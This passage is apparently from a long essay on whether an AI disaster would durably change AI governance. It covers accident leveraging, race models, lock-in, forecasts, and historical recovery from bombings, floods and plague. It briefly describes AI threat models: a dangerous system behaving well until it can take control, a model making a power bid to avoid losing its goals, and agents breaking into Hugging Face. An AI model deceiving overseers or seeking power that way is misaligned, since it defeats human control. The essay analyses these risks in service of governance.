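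The size of the disaster matters here too. One reader agreed that a large disaster would bring strong regulation but thought a small one would not, and small disasters are more likely. The post's prediction about millions of deaths is therefore weak evidence about the effects of the hospital attack.

In August 2026, one AI safety writer argued that no catastrophe was needed. Public concern had grown quickly that year, and less harmful incidents or job losses could increase it further. The writer also thought politicians would treat AI differently from most dangers once they realised it could kill them too. Governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament. The nuclear example only partly supports the argument, because the two governments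 understood the danger but could not agree on the details of disarmament, and they went on to build tens of thousands of warheads.

### Using accidents to win a ban

Philosophers have debated whether people who want to stop advanced AI should deliberately use accidents to do so. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine four ways humanity might survive AI. One is a "cultural plateau", in which humanity bans research that would make AI powerful enough to destroy it. Such a ban faces three obstacles: people disagree about the danger, AI offers great benefits, and each developer fears that its rivals will continue.

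Accidents could help with two of these obstacles. They might convince people that the danger is real, and they might give rival governments an obvious point of agreement, such as a ban on the capability that caused the harm. Economists call this a Schelling point, a solution people choose because they expect others to choose it too. But accidents would not reduce the benefits of AI, so the temptation to break the ban would remain.

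Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if an AI system clearly caused it, and if developers cannot prevent a repeat with a small technical change. Clear attribution is also one of the eight criteria in *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, the framework discussed earlier. Larger accidents are more likely to produce a ban but less likely to happen. The hospital attack fits the third condition poorly, because the company behind the system could say that it had blocked the gang's method.

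They then argue that safety work can make a later catastrophe more likely by preventing a smaller accident. In their "Crucial Scenario", a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody restrains AI development, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets around the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, the survivors might have banned further research. They recommend more work on "accident leveraging", which means raising the chance that an accident or a near miss leads to a ban.

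An estimate of the lives a disaster would save has to include the chance that it makes matters worse. Suppose the destruction of a city of 500,000 people created a one-in-10,000 chance of a ban that saved eight billion. The expected number of lives saved would be 800,000, so if the ban were the only possible effect, even a very small and speculative chance of it could justify letting the city be destroyed. But if the disaster were equally likely to start a military race that ended in extinction, the expected benefit would disappear and the 500,000 deaths would remain. Cappelen and colleagues say that the downside of preventing accidents is hard to estimate, and they do not conclude that safety workers should let any particular accident happen.

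In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred, two philosophers at the University of Oslo, reject the strategy on ethical and practical grounds. They doubt that it is ethical to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be necessary. They also expect companies to describe a small accident as a fixable fault, and an accident too large to dismiss this way might come too late. Their biggest practical worry is that there may be no serious accidents to use, because a dangerous system might behave well until it was powerful enough to take control.

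Sterri and Skjelbred would rather make use of job losses. If AI replaced workers quickly, unions in many countries could unite against it, along with small businesses that stood to lose money. Mass unemployment would be hard to dismiss as a technical fault. The job losses would have to be rapid, because otherwise workers might blame themselves, and governments could win them over with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who want a ban might temporarily support policies that speed up automation.

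This alternative has some of the same faults. Its authors concede that deliberately allowing widespread job losses is ethically dubious, but they think it less objectionable than using accidents, since society already allows firms to replace workers with machines. They also admit that mass unemployment could increase support for authoritarian politicians and make more skilled people willing to misuse AI. Some campaigners would have to encourage automation while others organised its victims, and the plan could fail if the public found out.

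In *AI Survival Stories - Responses to Critics* (2025), Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never supported causing or allowing accidents, only making good use of those that occur. They know of no good example of labour unrest that led to a permanent ban on automation, and cite the Luddites, English textile workers who opposed new machinery and failed. New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, under a law partly motivated by fears about automation. They also point out that angry workers in the United States have little influence over Chinese policy, and that AI becomes harder to remove as more of the economy depends on it.

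Their clarification answers much of the ethical objection but does not resolve a problem in the original article. They suggested there that supporters of accident leveraging may have reason to prefer liability rules, which hold companies responsible after an accident, to licences that companies must obtain beforehand, partly because liability rules are less likely to prevent accidents. Someone who chose a weaker rule for that reason would be doing more than preparing for accidents. In their reply, they use "allowing" in a narrow sense that applies mainly to people who are expected to help and know that they could prevent the harm. A legislator choosing between the two systems might well be such a person.

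Hoping for a disaster harms nobody by itself, but some campaigners for a pause still find it callous and believe it distracts from the work of preventing disasters. The August 2026 argument includes a political objection as well, that campaigners would find it very hard to explain to the public that they had expected deaths and thought them necessary to make people understand. Preparing for a disaster avoids most of these problems. A campaigner can draft a good licensing law in advance, try just as hard to prevent an attack on a hospital, and propose the law if the attack happens anyway.

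### Lessons that do not transfer

Beckstead considered whether a catastrophe could improve humanity's prospects by serving as a warning, but argued that people usually learn lessons about the danger they have just experienced. Supporters of better pandemic protection often cite the 1918 influenza, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. A level 1 event would therefore do extreme harm in return for better preparation against one type of risk.

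Sören Mindermann objected in the comments on the GiveWell essay that the influenza did not result from a failure of global coordination. He suggested that a catastrophe caused by such a failure might teach countries to cooperate on other problems. Beckstead replied that failures of coordination have probably contributed to many terrible wars, but that those wars do not seem to have made countries much better at cooperating on climate change.

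His objection is somewhat weaker when applied to a mid-sized AI disaster, which would kill far fewer than hundreds of millions of people and would involve the same technology that might later cause an existential catastrophe. But AI poses different dangers, and a lesson about one may not apply to another. Governments would learn from the hospital attack that criminals can use AI to find weaknesses in software. They might respond with excellent rules on cybersecurity but none on systems that escape their developers' control. This would change governance permanently but have little effect on the risk of extinction.

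Beckstead also discussed whether a catastrophe could help by delaying advanced AI. If it set industry back further than science and social progress, humanity might be more mature by the time it built advanced AI. He doubted this, because it is hard to prepare for a technology decades in advance and because a catastrophe could damage the institutions that would have to manage the technology. Mindermann replied that those institutions might improve during the extra time. A mid-sized disaster would cause much less damage and delay, so there is less reason to worry about ruined institutions or to hope for decades of extra time.

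### Why one disaster could push both ways

A disaster can strengthen both the case for restraint and the case for making capable AI more widely available. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Some people in AI safety saw the break-in as the kind of warning they had been expecting. It also led Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop and share open security tools, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The alliance arose partly from frustration that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself and had to turn to Chinese ones.

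When developers compete, fear of a disaster can make them hurry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally. In a simplified version, the first developer to deploy wins 100 if its system is safe, and the follower wins nothing. If the system is unsafe, the disaster harms both equally.

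| Developer's beliefs | Cost of disaster | Value of leading | Value of following | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems are 90% likely to be safe | 50 | 85 | −5 | 90 |
| Both systems are 90% likely to be safe | 500 | 40 | −50 | 90 |
| Its own is 90% likely to be safe, its rival's 80% | 50 | 85 | −10 | 95 |
| Its own is 90% likely to be safe, its rival's 80% | 500 | 40 | −100 | 140 |

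If a warning shot convinces two competing developers that a disaster would be ten times as bad as they had thought, both are worse off. If they consider their systems equally safe, the advantage of leading stays the same. If each trusts its own system more, as competitors often do, the warning gives both a stronger reason to win the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that a warning shot will slow the race only if it changes the payoffs. A liability law could change them by making whoever caused the disaster pay for it, or an agreement could do so by requiring the winner to share its profits.

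The table leaves out the case where neither developer races. Suppose that case is worth 0 to each of them. If the harm from a disaster rose to 1,000 and both systems were 90% likely to be safe, leading would be worth −10 and following −100, so both developers would prefer a mutual halt. But if they expected the race to continue, they would still rather lead than follow. The same fear could therefore push governments to sign a treaty if they can check each other's compliance, or to race faster if they cannot.

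Responses within one country can also conflict. After the hospital attack, a licensing law might slow the leading developers while the defence ministry paid them to work faster. Either response could last for decades. Opposing effects complicate the search for evidence. If half of all such disasters permanently slowed a technology and the other half sped one up by the same amount, the average effect would be zero, even though every disaster had changed a technology's path.

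## The view that timing decides

A disaster's effects could matter permanently even if they fade, as long as lock-in happens before they are gone. A licensing law passed after the hospital attack might last only ten years, but if in its eighth year it determined who controlled the first AI systems able to run a country, its consequences could outlast it by centuries. On this view, the size of an effect thirty years later matters less than its size when the long-run future is being decided.

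The philosopher William MacAskill makes the general case in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). His subject is wider than disasters. He is answering a common objection to long-term planning, which is that the effects of anything people do now will eventually "wash out" unless it causes or prevents extinction. To escape the objection, he says, an effect must meet three conditions:

- it is path-dependent, so it could easily have failed to happen if history had gone another way;
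- it is extremely persistent, and can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, even if that is very long;
- it is predictable in expected value, which means that knowing about it should change one's estimate of how good the distant future will be.

A law that would have passed without the hospital attack fails the first condition. A law that legislators repeal after ten years, with no further consequences, fails the second. The third condition is the hardest to meet. The attack might permanently change which company leads AI development, but if nobody can tell whether the new leader will use its position better than the old one, people have no reason to call the change good or bad, and it gives them no guidance about what to do.

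### What lock-in means

MacAskill takes his definition of lock-in from Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They call a feature of the world locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards.

Under this definition, a society can be locked in even if it could still change. Its rulers might be free to alter their laws at any time but never want to, which MacAskill considers one of the central cases. A locked-in society can also keep changing within limits. If the United States rather than China came to dominate the world after superintelligence was invented, its system of government might change many times, but the world could still be on a different course from the one it would have taken under China. "Notable" and "far fewer" are matters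 of degree, so no sharp line separates lock-in from ordinary path dependence.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. A one-in-three chance that everything becomes fixed, with no change otherwise, would give the same average fall. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than extinction or a takeover by AI. The figure is his personal judgment and isn't derived from a model.

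### How the future could become fixed

The most detailed mechanism involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Finnveden and colleagues define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It could train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, put that AGI in charge of the police and the army, and store copies of it in many places. If a later version seemed to have drifted, officials could start up the original and consult it. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

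Digital copying makes such a system far more durable than any written text. If each copy has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of containing an error at a given point, the chance that most copies are wrong there is about three in a million with three copies and one in 100 million with five. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that an AGI's goals would stay the same as it learned about the world, so they suggest regular resets. They conclude that AGI would make it feasible for an institution to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They say much less about how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

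Concentrated power is another mechanism. Authoritarian governments have always relied on soldiers and officials who might rebel, and most have had foreign enemies. Loyal AI systems could replace those soldiers and officials, and a government that dominated the world would have no foreign enemies. The death of leaders may be a smaller obstacle than people tend to think. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

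AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that neither the United States nor China is likely to gain a large enough lead to dominate the other. It bases this partly on researchers' growing scepticism that AI will suddenly begin to improve itself much faster than humans can. Several prominent forecasts moved in the opposite direction in late 2026, which weakens this part of the argument.

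Power could also become permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for ten years and uses that time to make itself secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After ten such stages the government would have lasted more than 10,000 years, but even with a 90% chance of success at each stage, its chance of completing all ten is only about 35%.

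If lock-in can begin this way, a disaster could help start it. MacAskill expects leaders to build infrastructure such as mass surveillance during a period of very fast AI progress, partly to prevent catastrophes. The hospital attack would give them a strong reason to build it early. The emergency powers would then be the relevant effect on governance, though they might seem modest and temporary at first.

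### Half-life and the time remaining

The fading-gap formula given earlier can be rewritten in terms of half-life. If an effect has a half-life of h years and lock-in comes T years after the disaster, the share of the effect that remains is

share remaining = 2^(−T/h)

Suppose the government responds to the hospital attack by hiring 400 extra AI inspectors, and half of the remaining extra posts disappear every five years. If lock-in comes three years after the attack, 264 of the posts (66%) still exist, and these inspectors could check the systems that will shape everything afterwards. If lock-in comes after 30 years, about six posts (under 2%) remain.

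| Years from disaster to lock-in | Half-life of 2 years | Half-life of 5 years | Half-life of 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 87% | 97% |
| 3 | 35% | 66% | 90% |
| 10 | 3% | 25% | 71% |
| 30 | Under 0.01% | 1.6% | 35% |

If an effect's half-life is at least as long as the time left before lock-in, at least half of it will survive until then. A small effect that lasts can therefore matter more than a large one that fades.

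Uncertainty about the date of lock-in increases the expected effect. Suppose lock-in is equally likely to come after three years or after 30, and an effect has a half-life of five years. The effect would be at 66% of its original size after three years and 1.6% after 30, which averages to 34%. At the average date, 16.5 years away, it would be at only 10%. Almost all of the expected effect comes from the early date, so someone who thinks lock-in is probably decades away should still take temporary effects seriously if there is a fair chance that it is close.

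Forecasts of AGI span most of the table. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They define its arrival as roughly the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) describes other revised forecasts from the same month. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought AI could take over within six to 12 months, and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, though many people remained sceptical.

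A panel of experts and experienced forecasters put AGI much later, with a median forecast of 2050, according to the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026). The forecast is for AI that outperforms a top-10% expert in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. If a disaster happened at the end of 2026 and its effects halved every five years, less than 4% of the original effect would remain in 2050.

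The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the evidence that changed the November forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also gives a reason to be cautious about late dates. He compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to advance more slowly. Superforecasters, the people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress most.

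Lock-in itself could come earlier or later than AGI, and none of these is a forecast of it. *The date of AI Takeover* argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people who want to reduce the danger lose most of their ability to do so, and that this could come years before AI visibly transforms the economy. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that developing systems stable enough to preserve an institution could take extra time after AGI is invented.

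### A disaster that comes too late

In the formula, the whole effect is present from the first day, which fits a fall in share prices better than a new law. Legislators have to agree on a text, and regulators have to write guidance and hire staff. New York's RAISE Act was still nine months from taking effect when the governor signed its amendment.

Suppose that the 400 inspectors cannot start work until two years after the attack, and that their number then declines with the same five-year half-life. If lock-in comes one year after the attack, no inspectors are working yet. If it comes after three years there are 348, and after ten years 132. A disaster therefore matters more the closer it is to lock-in, until there is too little time for the response to start, when its effect drops sharply.

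*The Lemoine Effect*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a warning shot is more likely to never come, come too late or produce a confused response than to shock the world into taking the danger seriously. *Preparing for a warning shot* is more optimistic about the timing because developers now retrain and replace their models frequently. A model that expected to lose its current goals might make a clumsy bid for power before it was strong enough to succeed, which would leave more time to respond.

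Delay affects some responses much more than others. A company can withdraw a model in an afternoon, and customers can move to a competitor within weeks. A very late disaster is therefore more likely to change who leads or the immediate speed of progress than to change legislation. Campaigners can shorten the wait by drafting a law in advance, but passing and enforcing it still takes time.

### A disaster that moves the date

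A disaster may also change how much time remains before lock-in. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast. But if a disaster in 2027 led to such a delay, and if lock-in came with superintelligence, the time remaining would rise from three years to 13. An effect with a five-year half-life would then have 16% of its initial strength at lock-in, instead of 66%.

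That fall does not make the disaster less important, because the disaster would also cause the ten-year delay. The delay could change which governments were in power and how well engineers understood their systems. The formula measures how much of one particular response survives, so it can miss the most important consequence.

A disaster could also leave less time for governing AI if it occupied governments more than developers, like the pandemic in *Warning shots for AI existential risk*. If lock-in were five years away and governments spent two of those years on the emergency, they would have three left for AI. A military race after a disaster could shorten the period further by speeding up AI development.

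### Whether lock-in will come at all

MacAskill argues that constant change in the past does not mean change will continue forever. He is responding to the objection that history seems to count against any prediction of permanence, since empires have fallen, religions have split, and most attempts to control the distant future have failed. History could still settle the way a roulette ball does, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest in one slot.

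The analogy shows only that a long period of change can end. He argues separately that technology could remove several causes of change. People would no longer have to die and hand power to a generation with different values, and they could design AI systems to share their values. Once a society had made nearly every possible discovery, new inventions would stop disrupting it.

The economist Robin Hanson is unconvinced. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of an earlier book by MacAskill, he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive any individual, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that software can in principle last for ever but "consistently rots". Hanson thinks permanent control would require one power to pull ahead of all others extremely quickly, which he doubts will happen. The regular resets to a protected original that Finnveden and colleagues propose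 might prevent some of this decay, but nobody has yet tested them on an institution run by AI.

Hanson also warns that central powers strong enough to prevent a premature lock-in could cause one themselves. This would apply to a global AI regulator that governments created after a disaster. Its supporters might intend it to prevent a lock-in, but later leaders could use the same powers to impose one.

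Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, takes lock-in seriously but calls it a weak point in his case that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he argues that technology could remove most causes of social change but might not end military competition. He describes three possible futures: governments might lock in whatever they chose, competition might continue and fill the galaxy with the most ambitious and productive beings, or society might remain truly open, perhaps because people had deliberately protected its diversity.

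If competition decides the outcome, 264 extra inspectors in one country will probably make no difference, even if they are still working when the competition begins. The same is true if societies with very different starting points eventually reach similar moral conclusions, a possibility that *AGI and Lock-in* leaves open. To have a permanent effect, a disaster would have to influence which kind of future arrived, or something else that future depended on.

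One general argument for eventual lock-in is that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a state it never leaves will almost certainly enter one given enough time. With a chance of 0.1% a year, lock-in becomes more likely than not after about 700 years. But a temporary effect could fade long before then. The chance of lock-in within the first 30 years would be only 3%, and after 700 years an effect with a half-life of five years would be too small to measure. The timing view therefore holds only if lock-in is possible and would come fairly soon.

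### What divides the three views

The three views make different predictions about five questions, and past disasters offer evidence on most of them:

- Do shocks generally fade? If cities and economies usually return to their earlier paths, that favours the first view, though a slow return would leave room for the third.
- Do accidents redirect technologies? Cases in which an accident permanently stopped or changed a technology would support the second view, provided that the technology was not already in decline.
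- Do laws made after disasters last? A law with a half-life of 50 years could survive until even a late lock-in, while one that legislators weaken within three years would need lock-in to be very near.
- What have AI incidents done so far? They are much smaller than the hospital attack, but they show how today's governments, companies and customers react to harm from AI.
- How much time remains? If lock-in is 30 years away, only durable effects are likely to matter. If it is three years away, a response that everyone expects to be temporary could still shape the outcome, but only if it takes effect in time.

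## How cities, populations and economies recover from shocks

We can test whether the effects of shocks fade by looking at many past cases, most of them far more destructive than the hospital attack. People have usually returned to places emptied by bombs or floods. National economies have recovered less well from financial crises, and some political changes have lasted long after the population recovered.

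### Bombed cities and districts

*Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) studied 303 Japanese cities before and after the Second World War. American bombers targeted 66 cities and destroyed about half of the built-up area in a typical target. A single raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed at least 80,000 people. But about 80% of the cities in the sample, including Kyoto, were almost undamaged, so their growth gives some idea of how the bombed cities would have grown without the bombing.

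The test is whether the cities that lost the most growth during the war gained the most afterwards. In simplified form:

growth after the war = c × growth during the war + other influences

Growth here means growth compared with other cities. If c is 0, a city's wartime loss doesn't affect its later growth, so the loss is permanent. If c is −1, the city regains everything it lost. Because a city might also have shrunk during the war for reasons unrelated to bombing, Davis and Weinstein used only the part of each city's wartime change that deaths and destroyed buildings could predict.

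| Post-war period | Allows for growth before the war? | c | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1960 | No | −1.048 | All of it |
| 1947–1960 | Yes | −0.759 | 76% |
| 1947–1965 | Yes | −1.027 | All of it |

The second row allows for the possibility that the Americans happened to bomb fast-growing cities more heavily, which would make the recovery look stronger than it was. On this more cautious estimate, 24% of the loss remained after 13 years, which implies a half-life of a little over six years if the gap closed at a constant rate. The 1965 estimate has a wide margin of error, and a typical city could still have been missing more than a quarter of its lost growth. Even so, the results clearly rule out most of the damage being permanent.

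Most of the missing people had not died but had left because their homes had burned down, so the cities may have recovered because people were attached to them and came back. That explanation fits Hiroshima and Nagasaki less well. The atomic bombs immediately killed about 21% of Hiroshima's population and 8.5% of Nagasaki's. Many Japanese feared radiation and discriminated against survivors, and other cities of similar size were nearby. Both cities still returned to their pre-war growth trends, though Hiroshima took a little longer than most. Government money explains little of the recovery, since it added less than one percentage point to the post-war growth of the most heavily damaged cities.

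In a second study, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (2004), Davis and Weinstein looked at eight manufacturing industries in 114 Japanese cities. The typical city recovered its share of the country's manufacturing and even the industries it had before.

Davis and Weinstein think the main reason is geography. A fire does not move a harbour or a river, so the advantages that first attracted people remain. The regions of Japan that were most crowded in 725 were mostly still the most crowded in 1998. Within Hiroshima, however, geography explains less. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, which uses records for individual city blocks, shows that the ruined centre was the main hub of business again within five years, and that observable advantages, natural or otherwise, do not explain this. Perhaps the recovery depended on people expecting it, with shopkeepers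 going back to the centre because they thought customers and other shopkeepers would too.

Japan was already an industrial country, and a poorer one might have found it harder to rebuild. Economists call it a "poverty trap" when a region becomes too poor to save and invest, and so stays poor. Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, looked for such traps in 584 Vietnamese districts. The United States dropped at least three times as many tons of bombs in the Vietnam War as in the Second World War, and about 70% of what fell on Vietnam hit 10% of the districts.

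Military commanders did not choose their targets at random, so Miguel and Roland used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the border between North and South Vietnam, to predict how heavily it was bombed. American and Soviet negotiators had chosen that line in 1954 for reasons unrelated to the prospects of nearby districts. Miguel and Roland estimated that going from no bombing to average bombing raised a district's 1999 poverty rate by 0.8 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.5. The average poverty rate was 41%. Heavily bombed provinces seem to have been somewhat poorer in the early 1990s, but spending per person then grew faster there, and the difference had largely disappeared by 2002. A corrigendum (Miguel and Roland, 2023) fixed an error that had placed districts about two degrees too far north, which changed the estimates only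 modestly.

The recovery was not wholly automatic, since there is evidence that the government invested more in heavily bombed regions in the early 1980s. Also, because the study compares districts with one another, it cannot detect harm that the war did to the whole country. In 2005, income per person was $3,256 in Vietnam and $8,666 in Thailand, and Miguel and Roland think Vietnam might have been much richer without the war, though they call this speculative. The Japanese study has the same limitation, as would a study of the hospital attack that compared the company responsible with its competitors. If the attack slowed them all equally, the comparison would show no effect on the speed of AI progress.

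Neighbouring Laos did not recover in the same way. *Collateral Damage* (2024), by Valencia Caicedo and Riaño, links American bombing that was one standard deviation heavier to 7.1% lower income per person almost fifty years after the war. Laos is still severely contaminated with unexploded bombs, as the paper points out, so in a sense the shock never ended. Vietnam had unexploded bombs too, but injuries from them fell quickly in the 1980s and 1990s.

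### Floods and the return to danger

A river that has flooded once will probably flood again, whereas a war may never recur. In *Flooded Cities* (2020), Kocornik-Mina, McDermott and colleagues studied 53 floods between 2003 and 2008 that each displaced at least 100,000 people. The floods hit 1,868 cities in 40 countries. The researchers used satellite images of lights at night to measure economic activity. A city's lights dimmed by 2% to 8% in the year of the flood and typically recovered fully within a year.

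They recovered just as quickly in low-lying areas, which are three to four times as likely to flood as higher ground. Kocornik-Mina and colleagues see this as only partly good news, because it puts people back in the path of the next flood. A quick recovery can mean that nobody has learned from the disaster. If AI development recovered this way after the hospital attack, hospitals would be as exposed to a second attack as they were to the first.

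Newly settled areas were an exception. Flooding caused a larger and longer decline in places that had shown no lights in 1992. People there had invested less, so they had less to lose by leaving, and they probably knew less about the local risk, so they had more to learn from the flood. Many AI users are in a similar position. A hospital that has relied on an AI system for ten years would probably return to it after an attack, but one that installed it last month might not.

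Repeated damage can also cause lasting decline where a single flood does not. Dunwich was one of the largest towns in England in 1086, but over the following centuries floods carried away its land, and it lost more than 95% of its people.

### Several possible outcomes, each of them stable

Some towns have kept their people even after losing the advantage that created them. Traders on early American rivers had to unload their boats at rapids and carry the goods overland, a practice called portage. Towns such as Richmond, at the falls of the James River, grew up at these places. Canals and railways then made portage unnecessary. In *Portage and Path Dependence*, Bleakley and Lin (2012) studied what happened to these towns.

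They compared places within 15 miles of an old portage site with other places in the same river basins, and estimated that present-day density is 50% to 110% higher near the old sites, depending on the measure. Over the century after portage became obsolete, people and businesses became, if anything, more concentrated in these towns.

Bleakley and Lin checked whether the towns had survived because of something valuable left over from the past, such as a large stock of old houses or better transport links, but found little evidence of it. They favour coordination as the explanation. People and firms want to be near each other, and many sites along a river would do equally well. Once enough of them have gathered at one site, nobody gains by moving alone. Economists call this multiple equilibria, meaning that several outcomes are possible and each is stable once people settle on it.

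This seems to contradict the Japanese evidence, in which Davis and Weinstein found no sign of multiple equilibria, but the shocks were different. Bombs destroyed buildings without changing the geography, while canals and railways removed a geographical advantage but left the buildings standing. Bleakley and Lin add that natural advantages vary more from place to place in Japan than in the fairly flat parts of America they studied. People tend to return to a site that is clearly the best, but when many sites are equally good, an early accident can decide the outcome for a century or more.

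The technical direction of AI could resemble either case. If autonomous agents are more useful than tools that wait for approval, developers will return to agents after a disaster. If the two are about equally useful, a disaster that pushed developers towards the tools could have a lasting effect, because engineers would learn to build them and customers would arrange their work around them. The effect would probably be greater if the disaster came before developers had settled on a design.

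A disaster can also move people from one stable outcome to a better one. Richard Hornbeck and Daniel Keniston studied the 1872 fire that destroyed a large part of central Boston and killed 13 people. Before the fire, a landlord who put up a fine building on a shabby street could not charge much more rent, so each waited for the neighbours to rebuild first. Afterwards everyone had to rebuild at once, and each owner could expect good buildings next door. According to the American Economic Association's *How the Great Fire of 1872 helped Boston grow* (2017), land in and around the burned area rose in value by about $13 million, slightly more than the $12 million the lost buildings had been worth. By 1882, buildings in the area were worth 67% more than they would have been without the fire.

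Fires that burned down a single building typically had no such effect on land values. The owner rebuilt, but the rest of the street stayed as it was. The Great Fire had this effect because it forced many owners to rebuild at the same time. Something similar may have happened in San Francisco, since Siodla (2012) attributes much of the change in that city's structure between 1899 and 1915 to the 1906 fire.

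Boston's landlords were in much the same position as AI companies that would accept stricter safety rules only if their rivals did too. A large disaster might get these companies to act together where a small incident would not. But Boston was growing fast and had hardly any building regulations, so it had a lot of room for improvement. The fire also did little to advance plans that required owners to give something up. Owners mostly resisted the city's attempts to widen the streets, and efforts to gather the bootmakers in one street largely failed. Safety rules that cost companies money also require a sacrifice, so they seem more like the street widening than the better buildings.

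### Economies that stay below their old trend

Hysteresis means that shocks affect an economy's output even after they are over. Cerra, Fatás and Saxena review the case for it in *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*. Economists had long treated recessions as temporary departures from a trend that had other causes, but a decade after the 2008 financial crisis, output in many advanced economies was still clearly below its earlier trend.

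A recession can cause the permanent shift in level described earlier by interrupting the things that make an economy grow. Companies spend less on research and equipment, and unemployed people miss the chance to gain skills. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Research on the Dynamics of Climate and the Macroeconomy* (2024), the economist Laurence Ball said that discussions of hysteresis usually concern levels rather than growth rates.

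An earlier study of 190 countries, Cerra and Saxena's *Growth Dynamics* (2008), found that output showed no significant rebound, on average, after financial crises and some kinds of political crisis, but partly recovered after civil wars. Unlike civil wars, financial crises don't destroy roads and factories, so the survival of physical assets evidently doesn't guarantee recovery.

Economists disagree about whether recessions cause lasting losses. Milton Friedman compared the economy to a string stretched along the underside of a board, which springs back to the board after being plucked downwards. On this view, a deeper recession should bring a stronger recovery. Other economists accept that the losses last but think that slower technological progress caused both the recession and the lower path after it. Estimates can also exaggerate the losses from a crisis if they extend the trend of a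 boom that had pushed output above a sustainable level. It would be easy to make the same mistake about an AI disaster that came at the peak of an investment boom.

Policy can also change the outcome. Ball attributed the fast recovery from the American recession of the early 1980s to aggressive monetary policy, and contrasted it with the slow recovery after 2008. Workers may be more resilient than the theory suggests. At the same workshop, the economic historian Vellore Arthi reported that people whose early careers were hit hardest by the Great Depression later did as well as others, or better, partly because it sped up their move into different occupations and industries.

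Researchers disagree more sharply about natural disasters. In *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2014), Solomon Hsiang and Amir Jina reconstructed every country's exposure to tropical cyclones from 1950 to 2008 and compared each country's growth before and after storms. They found that income fell below its earlier trend and did not recover within 20 years. A cyclone more severe than 90% of the others left income per person 7.4% lower two decades later. The loss built up through slightly slower growth over about 15 years.

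Cavallo, Galiani and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Catastrophic Natural Disasters and Economic Growth* (2013). For each country that suffered a large disaster, they combined data from unaffected countries to estimate how it would have grown without the disaster. Only extremely large disasters seemed to reduce output in the long run, and that result came from two countries, Iran and Nicaragua, where revolutions followed. Once they controlled for the revolutions, even the largest disasters had no significant effect.

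Hsiang and Jina studied thousands of storms, so they could detect a yearly loss too small to see in a handful of cases, but a small error in the assumed trend could also add up to a large one over 20 years. Cavallo and colleagues had a more direct comparison for each country but few very large disasters. The flood study does not resolve their disagreement, because a city can relight its streets within a year with money that the rest of the country would have spent on something else. The Iranian and Nicaraguan cases suggest that the political aftermath of a disaster can affect later growth more than the physical damage does.

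### Population recovers, institutions diverge

Some of the Black Death's immediate consequences faded as the population grew again over the following decades, but the changes in relations between landlords and workers were much more far-reaching. Broadstreet (2022), a blog on historical political economy, discusses a review of the evidence by Remi Jedwab, Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama.

In much of western Europe, plague survivors could demand better terms because labour was scarce. This helped to end serfdom, the system that tied peasants to a lord's land, and weakened the nobility. In most of eastern Europe, landlords responded to the same scarcity by forcing peasants to stay, and serfdom grew. The number of deaths cannot explain this difference. Much depended on how those in power responded. Historians also disagree about how much of this change would have happened without the plague.

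The result took a long time to become clear. English landlords spent decades trying to restore the old arrangements before they had to give up. Five years after the plague, an observer could easily have concluded that the landlords had won.

Mexico followed a similar pattern after the Spanish conquest. Its indigenous population fell by somewhere between 50% and 95% in the first century of colonial rule, largely because of epidemics. By around 1800, people were again living in much the same places as around 1550, and the population densities of the two periods had a correlation of 0.83. The epidemics also changed who held the land and how the colony was governed, although some of those changes faded too.

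### What carries over to AI

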